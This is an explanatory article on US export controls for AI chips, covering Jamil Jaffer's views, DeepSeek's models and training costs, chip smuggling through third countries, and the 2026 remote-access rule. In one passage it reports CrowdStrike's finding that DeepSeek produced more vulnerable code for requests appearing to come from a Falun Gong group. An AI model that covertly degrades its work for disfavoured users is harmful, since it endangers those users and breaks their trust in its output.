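# Jamil Jaffer on US chip export controls, DeepSeek and China's AI progress

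## Who Jamil Jaffer is and how the US chip controls work

Jamil N. Jaffer is an American national-security lawyer who founded and directs the National Security Institute, a teaching and policy centre at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School in Virginia. Between May 2023 and September 2024 he testified before Congress at least four times on China or technology. One of his themes is the American effort to keep China from getting the chips used for advanced AI.

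That effort rests on export controls, which are rules that bar sending a product or technology abroad or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips, the processors (usually Nvidia's) that companies use to train and run AI models. The computing capacity available for that work is called compute. Developers use many thousands of chips at once to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a government that limits a rival's chips can hope to slow the rival's AI development. A public argument over whether that hope was realistic began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

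### Career and business interests

Jaffer began his government career under George W. Bush, as counsel to the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division and then as an associate counsel to the President. In Congress he was senior counsel to the House Intelligence Committee and later chief counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where, according to the National Security Institute's *Jamil N. Jaffer*, he was the lead architect of two sanctions laws against Russia. From 2015 to 2021 he was an executive at IronNet Cybersecurity, working for Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency. His background is in law, intelligence and economic pressure, not chip engineering, but he has some standing on AI policy. CISAC's *Jamil Jaffer*, a profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists artificial intelligence among the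 subjects he teaches, along with five years on an AI task force at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In a July 2024 podcast, George Mason University's *Cybersecurity and the global threats of tomorrow*, Jaffer called the institute an academic centre that is also "something of a think tank", with 60 to 70 advisers, mostly former senior officials, and more than 100 fellows. They come from both parties but, by his account, share the belief that America should lead in the world.

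He also has business roles. Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and advanced technology, announced him as a venture partner in *National Security Expert Jamil N. Jaffer Joins Paladin Capital as Venture Partner* (2023), and Paladin Capital Group's *Venture Partners* (2026) still lists him. His current title is unclear, because Paladin Capital Group's profile *Jamil Jaffer* calls him "Venture Partner and Strategic Advisor" in one line and "Chief Strategy Officer" in the next. Paladin, CISAC and the institute all list him as an adviser to Beacon Global Strategies, a strategic advisory firm, as did the biography he gave the House Rules Committee (2023). The three later profiles are undated, so the Beacon role is probably current, but not certainly. The same is true of his seat on the advisory board of U.S. Strategic Metals, a cobalt producer. The later profiles omit three other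 ties listed in the 2023 biography, to IronNet, Amber and Falcon Eclipse Ventures.

None of the companies in these biographies makes AI chips, but some stand to gain from policies Jaffer recommends. In May 2023 he urged Congress to support domestic and allied supplies of critical minerals with cheaper capital and tax credits, and he disclosed his U.S. Strategic Metals role in a footnote to that testimony. He testifies in a personal capacity, and his disclosed interest isn't evidence that his argument is wrong.

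Jamil Jaffer is a different person from Jameel Jaffer, the civil-liberties lawyer who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Nation's *Jameel Jaffer* (2013) outlines the lawyer's career.

### Jaffer's position before 2025

Before DeepSeek became famous, Jaffer was hawkish about China but wary of rules that would make American companies lose their lead. He addressed export controls most directly in his written testimony of 10 May 2023 to the House Rules Committee, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* (Jaffer, 2023). There he called export controls and American investment in China the two "thorniest issues" in pushing back against Beijing. He wanted a new multilateral regime, with effective enforcement, so that the United States and its allies would restrict the same things. The existing body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, makes decisions by consensus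 and includes Russia; Jaffer had written a law-review article on strengthening it. In the testimony he added the condition that Congress should make sure controls do not limit American competitiveness while other countries undercut them. He saw the chip restrictions as protecting technology central to the American and allied advantage, and he interpreted China's cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, as an attempt to coerce Washington into lifting them.

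Jaffer's proposals went beyond export controls. The same testimony opposed regulating technology companies by size, arguing that the United States and its allies already had a significant lead in AI and chip design and could lose it through regulation. Two months later, *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation* (Jaffer, 2023) recommended American and allied policies to support innovation. On the 2024 podcast he called it "crazy" to buy semiconductors from China, and just as crazy to educate the world's best students and then send them home. By September 2024 he was describing China as the defining national-security challenge for the United States, in a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition* (2024). Speaking partly about his own industry as a venture partner,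 he also asked Congress to work with investors who pledge to avoid adversaries' technology, and mentioned a group of 20 that he had helped to assemble.

Jaffer's May 2023 testimony is about alliances, enforcement and cost. He did not discuss the narrower question of which chips to restrict. BIS had to revise its initial choice of chips after about a year.

### How the controls work

BIS usually restricts a sale by requiring a licence and reviewing applications with a "presumption of denial", which in practice is nearly the same as a ban. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, which include nearly every advanced chip. A Chinese company cannot lawfully avoid the restrictions by buying through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Vietnam. Yet BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions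 of dollars of exports, as the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) points out in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how carefully exporters check their own customers.

The controls in their modern form date from 7 October 2022. Earlier rules had mostly targeted particular Chinese companies, above all Huawei. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes how the new ones covered the whole country and most of the supply chain, combining limits on products, uses, users and the activities of Americans. China lost access to the best AI chips, the American machinery for making such chips, components for building that machinery, and the help of American engineers at advanced Chinese plants.

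BIS set two thresholds for the chips themselves, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, scored 4,992 because it performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which was the A100's speed. The newer H100 exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin.

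Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large model. Engineers divide the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results, and a chip waiting for data sits idle. If BIS had limited only computing power, buyers could have connected many slightly weaker chips instead. Controlling only chips that exceeded both limits also let BIS leave ordinary products alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded the computing limit, but its connections were slow, so it remained legal to export.

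The weakness of the rule was that it covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could sell to China again by bringing a chip under just one of them. In 2023 it introduced the H800, which has the same computing power for AI work as the H100 but has its fast links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used the H800 to train the models that made its name.

To see how the H800's slower links affect training, suppose, as an invented example, that in one step each chip computes for a second and then moves 100 gigabytes. The transfer takes about 0.11 seconds on an H100 and 0.25 on an H800, so the whole step takes around an eighth longer on the H800. The real penalty depends on the model and on the engineers, who can hide much of it by having chips compute and communicate at the same time. The H800 was a poor place to set the limit because good programming could reduce the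 effect of the slower links, and the chip's raw computing power was left intact.

BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping link speed as a test. Any chip with a computing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections. This included the H800, which scored about 15,800. BIS also added a measure of performance density, the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit, for the customer to rejoin. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in a middle band, which began at a score of 2,400 for moderately dense designs.

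Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368. The table compares the four chips using Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre versions.

| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Open to Chinese buyers without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Not since October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Not since October 2022 |
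| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Yes, as of January 2025 |

The H20 reverses the design of the H800. It has about 15% of the H100's computing power, which makes it weak for training, but its links are as fast as the H100's and its memory is faster. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is answering users. To produce each word or word fragment, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and the processor often sits idle until they arrive. An H20 can therefore compete with far more powerful chips at this task. The H20's legal status changed more than once after January 2025.

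The H20 may be partly a loophole, but it also serves one of the aims of the controls. According to CSIS, they are meant to deny China advanced AI chips, stop it from making or buying substitutes, and soften the loss to American companies by letting them keep selling weaker products. Because of the third aim, there will always be a best chip that companies can legally sell to China, and Nvidia will design one. That aim is also close to the concern about competitiveness that Jaffer had raised with Congress.

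In December 2024 BIS stopped sales to China of all but older versions of high-bandwidth memory, which modern AI chips depend on. Only Micron and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung sell it in quantity. Before the rule, Chinese firms such as Huawei could buy stacks of this memory in bulk for AI chips of their own design. The rule covered only stacks sold separately, so the same memory could still go to China if it was already mounted on an H20. BIS also added 140 companies to its Entity List, a register of buyers who need a special licence.

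The December rule exempted countries that adopted matching controls on chipmaking machinery, notably Japan and the Netherlands, from its wider foreign reach. South Korea had no such controls and was not exempt. This arrangement is the closest Washington came to the allied regime Jaffer had asked for in 2023, though it relied as much on US legal power over foreign companies as on agreement.

The value of the controls depends partly on timing, a central point in the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. If AI transforms economies and armies within two or three years, a temporary shortage of chips could be decisive. If it takes a decade or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to.

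### The AI diffusion rule

A rule about shipments to China leaves other routes open. One is diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a forbidden buyer, often through intermediaries in a third country. Another is remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a foreign data centre over the internet and imports nothing. (Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, needs no shipment of chips at all.)

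In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to deal with the third countries by regulating AI chips worldwide. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries were limited to roughly 50,000 top-end chips each through 2027, with larger amounts for governments and data-centre companies that accepted American security conditions. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In a public comment dated 15 May, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington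 think tank, recommended ways to strengthen the framework (FDD, 2025).

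## DeepSeek's models in early 2025 and whether the controls had failed

Jaffer was often on television in early 2025, but there are no known remarks by him about DeepSeek from January to April. The National Security Institute's *Video Appearances* lists him discussing TikTok, Gaza and Iran in those months. Several entries give only a channel and a date, so he may have discussed DeepSeek in one of those appearances. The institute also covered DeepSeek on its own podcast, with four other experts.

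Jaffer's earliest available comments on DeepSeek's early 2025 models date from 4 March 2026, more than a year later, and appear in the transcript of FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). When the moderator said that China had produced a competitive model at a much lower price, Jaffer interrupted to call it "stolen, as it turns out". He meant distillation, which he thought a recent report by the American developer Anthropic had proved.

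He also warned American companies that they build on DeepSeek and other Chinese models at their peril. He said DeepSeek's answers follow the Chinese state's line on Taiwan, Tiananmen Square and the Falun Gong religious movement, and inferred that there are subtler distortions nobody has noticed. He cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek produced more vulnerable code when the request appeared to come from a Falun Gong group. Running the model on one's own computers would not remove that risk, because the flaw would be in the code the model wrote.

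Jaffer was more measured about chips. He acknowledged "reasonable views on all sides", but thought that selling China high-end American chips, and perhaps midrange ones, would speed up its progress. He answered the objection that China will build its own chips anyway by saying that a delay of two or three years "might matter a lot". In January 2025, many people doubted that the controls had delayed China at all.

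### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese firm that trades shares by algorithm. DeepSeek released two models within a month. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose model that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) put at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of logic before it answers, as Matt Sheehan explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025). OpenAI had introduced this approach only the year before.

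DeepSeek built R1 from V3 using reinforcement learning. In the main step, the model makes many attempts at mathematics and programming problems, software checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Most of the computing had already gone into training V3.

V3 was cheap to train for its size largely because it uses a design called mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters, but a small routing component selects only about 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or word fragment), and the amount of calculation depends mainly on that smaller number. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones, so each chip had less data to store and move and could calculate faster.

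### The $5.6 million figure

The training cost estimate that made DeepSeek famous comes from its own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied the total hours its H800 chips had run by $2, an assumed hourly rental price per chip.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
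| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The company used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would supply those hours in about 57 days of continuous running. The arithmetic looks plausible, but people misread the result as the cost of building DeepSeek's models from scratch.

DeepSeek warned in the report that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure, not counting buildings or networking. DeepSeek also had access to far more hardware than that one cluster. Its parent already held 10,000 A100s in 2020, according to the National Security Data and Policy Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Virginia, and DeepSeek later acquired an unknown but substantial number of additional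 chips.

The $5.6 million is roughly what one successful training run cost a company that already had the chips, staff and experience. It is comparable to the cost of another company's final run, not to an American laboratory's annual budget. By that comparison V3 was still cheap, but less startlingly so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and supports export controls, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. Amodei was writing about a competitor, but he was right in principle that a model trained in late 2024 should cost less than an equally good one trained a year earlier, whoever trains it.

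### The market reaction

DeepSeek alarmed investors on 27 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost roughly $600 billion in value, which CBS News described as a record one-day drop for a US stock. By that day, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to Gregory Allen's March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. President Trump called DeepSeek's debut a "wake-up call".

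Investors in the crash were mainly betting that efficient models would reduce the demand for chips, though many commentators treated it as a verdict on the export controls. Had the investors been right, the controls would have lost much of their force, since a rival would have needed fewer of the chips the US was withholding. In a newsletter soon afterwards, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that Nvidia's shares had largely recovered and that the big developers had not scaled back their plans for more compute. It cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Cheaper training leads developers to train larger models, and cheaper answers attract more users.

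R1 itself was a reason to expect this, because a reasoning model produces far more text per question than an ordinary one and so needs more computing power to serve each user.

### The case that scarcity helped China

Two days after the crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that controls meant to slow China's AI progress may be speeding it up, because Chinese engineers who cannot get enough chips learn to do more with the ones they have. It also argued that overly broad controls cost American companies foreign sales while doing little for American leadership.

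People with quite different backgrounds found the first point persuasive. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that the constraints had "prompted some creative thinking", though she did not conclude that the controls were wrong. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar point to a House subcommittee. NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* quotes her as saying that in a technological cold war people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better".

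DeepSeek's engineering gives this some support, because part of V3's training design looks like a response to the H800's slow links. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data transfers, and scheduled most of those transfers to happen during calculation. They also avoided a common way of dividing up a model that puts heavy traffic on the connections Nvidia had slowed. They might have done less of this with H100s.

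Other savings have little to do with the controls. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers. A company with unlimited chips would also want these techniques, because they let it train a better model on the same hardware.

In a letter to the Commerce Department that became public in January 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that Nvidia's documents showed the company had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support". The committee wants stricter enforcement and chose its evidence to support that position. If that description is accurate, though, some of DeepSeek's efficiency came from an American supplier's help, which undercuts the argument that scarcity forced its engineers to rely on their own ingenuity.

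Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, it may still have slowed China's AI progress. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer has 10,000 chips under the controls and would have had 40,000 without them. To make up the difference, the shortage would have to lead the developer to get four times as much out of each chip as it otherwise would have. If the shortage only doubles its efficiency, it has the equivalent of 20,000 chips, half of what it would have had. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can apply them to much larger clusters.

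Brookings' argument is stronger over a longer period, because a shortage of American chips also creates customers for Chinese ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in an interview quoted by CyberScoop that many Chinese chip projects "can't get off the ground" because they lack a supporting technical community. Chinese developers have little reason to build that community while they can buy Nvidia's chips. Losing access to those chips gives them a reason, although it may be years before the resulting Chinese chips can compete.

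### The reply from the counterfactual

Defenders of the controls thought that if the purpose was to slow China down, critics should compare the China of 2025 with a China that could have bought every chip it wanted. A good Chinese model would show that the controls had failed only if they had been meant to stop China from making one.

Both sides put their case to Congress on 8 April 2025, at a House Science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek. Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) lists four witnesses: Stoyanovich; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which works on technology policy; and Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI at the Defense Department before joining CSIS.

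Thierer was the most dismissive of the controls. "We're not going to bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with trade restrictions from the analogue era, he wrote in testimony quoted in R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China's DeepSeek to U.S. national security*. This is surely true, but few defenders of the controls had promised to stop every advance.

Fist's best evidence came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang. Fist told CyberScoop that DeepSeek had relied on largely American-made technology, that this gave Washington leverage, and that by Liang's own account "the only thing holding them back is access to American chips". "Only" is too strong, since Liang also complained about the missing technical community. Liang also had an interest in seeing the restrictions lifted. Still, Liang was saying that DeepSeek wanted more chips, even though the company had supposedly shown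 them to be unimportant.

DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence about the badly drawn threshold of 2022 than about the stricter one that replaced it. A House committee report of April 2025 alleged that DeepSeek also used restricted chips, which would be a failure of enforcement. Allen thought it would take time, and new generations of chips, before anyone could judge the controls. A Chinese company can train a competitive model on a stock of H800s while its rivals are using H100s, but those H800s become less useful once the rivals have moved to chips several times as powerful.

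For this reason, some analysts thought DeepSeek showed that the controls needed fixing. RAND called for smarter controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological development, wanted Washington to restrict the H20 and block remote access.

The counterfactual argument is too easy to make. Whatever China achieves, a defender of the controls can say it would have achieved more without them. The argument can be tested only when it leads to a prediction.

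### What would separate the two readings

One such prediction concerns the gap between the best American and Chinese models. If a lack of chips is the main limit on China's progress, the gap should widen as American companies install new generations that China cannot buy, especially in the work that uses the most compute. If chip scarcity helps China on balance, the gap should keep closing even as China's share of the world's compute falls. Theft or smuggling could make the result harder to interpret, since either would let China keep up for reasons unrelated to ingenuity.

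A clearer test of the scarcity argument would compare companies within China, since some have better access to American chips than others, through old stocks or foreign data centres. If the argument is right, the companies with fewer chips should show larger gains in efficiency, large enough to make up for the missing hardware. The argument would be weakened if the leading Chinese models kept coming from the companies with the most compute. Nobody in the debate of early 2025 offered such a comparison, and DeepSeek is a poor example of a company that succeeded without American chips, because its parent had a large stock of them.

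Almost two years later, some analysts still believed in both mechanisms. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a 30 November article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, Tao (2026) cited Chinese analysts who expected tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing to some degree, but who also thought that demand for affordable AI services could hasten the move to Chinese chips. Tao also relayed a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the American lead through 2027. The admission carries some weight because a state-run paper has little reason to advertise that the controls work, but these are only forecasts.

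Jaffer is closest to the defenders. His estimate of a two- or three-year delay is a counterfactual claim, and a modest one, since it accepts that China will succeed eventually. He gave no source for the number and did not make clear whether he meant a delay in China's chips or in its AI. The two delays could differ a good deal if Chinese engineers can partly make up for worse hardware. He did not address the scarcity argument. On the cost to American companies, Brookings' other complaint, he said only that there were "important economic things to consider". In 2023 he had made American competitiveness a condition of his support for export controls.

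Jaffer's word "stolen" fits the evidence less well. At the April 2025 hearing the witnesses cautioned against dismissing China's gains as imitation, and Ewbank had already criticised the habit of seeing China as a "smash-and-grab" operation when real innovation was happening there. Distillation may account for some of what DeepSeek's models can do, but not for how DeepSeek scheduled traffic between its chips, which nobody could have copied from a chatbot's answers. If Jaffer is right that copying was the main reason for DeepSeek's success, chip controls can only partly protect the American lead, because they do nothing to stop distillation.

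## Enforcing the controls: smuggling, permitted sales and rented computing

Jaffer asked Congress for effective enforcement in May 2023, but he has no known later remarks on chip smuggling, the decisions to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 to China, or the remote-access rule of November 2026. Broadcast interviews may contain some. He is not among the 20 former officials and policy specialists who signed ARI's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 July 2025 to stop H20 sales. His institute's podcast covered the renewed sales in *Exporting Risk?*, but he was not one of the three speakers.

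Jaffer's closest known comment on this subject is a general one from March 2026, that selling China high-end American chips, and perhaps midrange ones, would speed up its progress. In 2023 he also argued that allies should restrict the same things and that controls should not put American companies at a disadvantage. The enforcement record since 2025 gives some evidence on each point.

### Diversion through third countries

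Nvidia's chips mostly reach data centres inside servers that other companies build and sell. A smuggler can use a company in a country to which exports need no licence to order servers, as if for its own use. The servers are then shipped to China, and every sale before the last one looks legal on paper.

Singapore came under suspicion after DeepSeek released R1, partly because Nvidia billed around a fifth of its revenue there. In February 2025 Singapore's trade ministry said that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, because multinationals often pay through a Singapore office for goods that go elsewhere. It also relayed Nvidia's statement that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. Later that month Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would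 receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia, and the case involved about $390 million. The charges may be consistent with the ministry's 1% figure, which appears to cover only Nvidia's own deliveries, because these servers came from other manufacturers.

Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, but its government says it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral ones. That helps explain why the men faced fraud charges. Under the kind of allied regime Jaffer wanted, sending the servers on could itself have been an offence. The case is good evidence for his 2023 argument, whether or not any of the chips reached DeepSeek.

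The direct allegations against DeepSeek rest on less evidence. In June 2025 Reuters reported a US official's claim that the company had evaded the controls. A March 2026 letter from Sen. Cotton's office cited a US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in one of China's autonomous regions. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, and Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips in China. The letter gives no evidence beyond the official's word.

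Smuggling in general is much better documented. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, two other businessmen were in custody, and investigators had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has said that the agency catches significant smuggling, but he worries that it is "just the tip of the iceberg".

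The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that draws on New York Times reporting, McGuire (2026) described how the company got its chips. In October 2023, BIS blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, one of its executives, to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

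Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips through other Nvidia customers. One of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Cotton's office put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at over $4.6 billion, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentioned reports of $12 billion in deals. Both figures are far larger than anything the Houston investigators seized, but neither is an estimate of how much went to China.

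### What the December 2026 hearing left unanswered

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators of both parties asked about smuggling, sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jensen Huang conceded, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought he had probably learned of the possibility around 2025.

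Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. McGuire considered this the most important question of the week because nobody can judge how much damage the diversion did without that number. It is also unclear which data centres received the chips and whether Nvidia ignored warning signs.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so. This statement is about Nvidia's beliefs, so it could be true even if many chips reached China. It may not settle the legal question either. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and developed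 software to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

McGuire saw at least a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia, which he took as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies. With a few hundred employees, BIS has little choice but to rely on them. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, so more may emerge about what the government knew.

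### Permitted sales: the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Li (2025) reported in *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips* that Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it about $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. On 14 July the company announced that it had applied to resume sales and that the government had assured it of licences.

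Officials gave conflicting reasons for the reversal. Lutnick presented it as a trade for China ending its rare-earths ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), said the H20 could go to China if Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that they did. If so, the H20 was worth little as a concession. Money became a third consideration the following month. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) describes an arrangement under which the government would take 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's permitted sales to China.

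The signatories of the July letter thought the H20 would do real harm. They said it beats even the H100 at inference, the work of running a trained model, which is true when memory speed is the bottleneck. They also expected the Chinese military to use the chips, and argued that with AI chips in short supply, every H20 takes components and factory capacity from American buyers. The best evidence that the H20 mattered was demand. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had together ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, according to a press report the signatories cited. Companies don't usually spend that much on chips that make no difference to them, so the orders support Jaffer's suspicion about midrange chips, if the H20 is what he meant.

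After Washington lifted its restriction on H20 chips, China's internet regulator banned Chinese firms from buying them, citing security concerns. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* suggests that China may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers or hold out for better chips.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a better chip than the H20. Its computing score of about 15,800 equals the H100's and is nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either's. On the morning of Trump's announcement, prosecutors in Houston had announced the smuggling case, which involved H100s and H200s. BIS put the decision into its rules on 13 January 2026. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that applications for the H200 and comparable chips had faced a presumption of denial, and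 that BIS would now judge them case by case. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports a worry, similar to the one in the letter, that production for China would displace chips for American customers.

A senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China as of 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Jaffer's claim that high-end chip sales speed up China's AI progress is plausible, but for at least the first two months of the policy there were no H200 sales to test it against.

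### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* names ByteDance and Alibaba as companies that train models this way. American export law was poorly suited to stopping this practice because it controls goods, software and technology, but renting out computing time is a service.

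The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gets around this by controlling chips according to their eventual use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to export or transfer an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world if it knows the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The nationality of the ultimate parent company counts, so a Chinese firm cannot escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

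"Significant" means a total computing score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 would have scored 2.7 times the limit. Assuming the same efficiency, a cluster just under the limit could have supplied the 2.8 million chip-hours behind V3 in about five months instead of two. The rule should therefore obstruct the largest training runs more than work on the scale of early DeepSeek. Operators may also try to keep Chinese customers in separate, unlinked data centres, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether they need to separate the compute at those sites.

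Data centres that already provided this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also used the rule to formally remove most of the diffusion framework, which it had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

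The licence requirement for Singapore would have applied to Megaspeed's purchases regardless of what its ownership papers showed. But for rented compute, BIS still relies on exporters and data centres to find out who actually owns their customers, and that check failed with Megaspeed. The rule also extends American control over five more countries, and there is no sign that they have adopted matching rules, so it is closer to Jaffer's demand for effective enforcement than to his demand for a shared regime.

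### How much compute China has

If the controls work, China should have much less compute than the United States. In April 2025, researchers working with Epoch AI published a survey of 500 AI supercomputers, compiled from public reports. About 75% of the total computing performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. This five-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because the survey covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing and predates most of the decisions described above. It also sorted machines by location, so a cluster that Alibaba rents in Malaysia would not count as Chinese. American companies have spent far more on data centres, which would have produced a gap even without controls.

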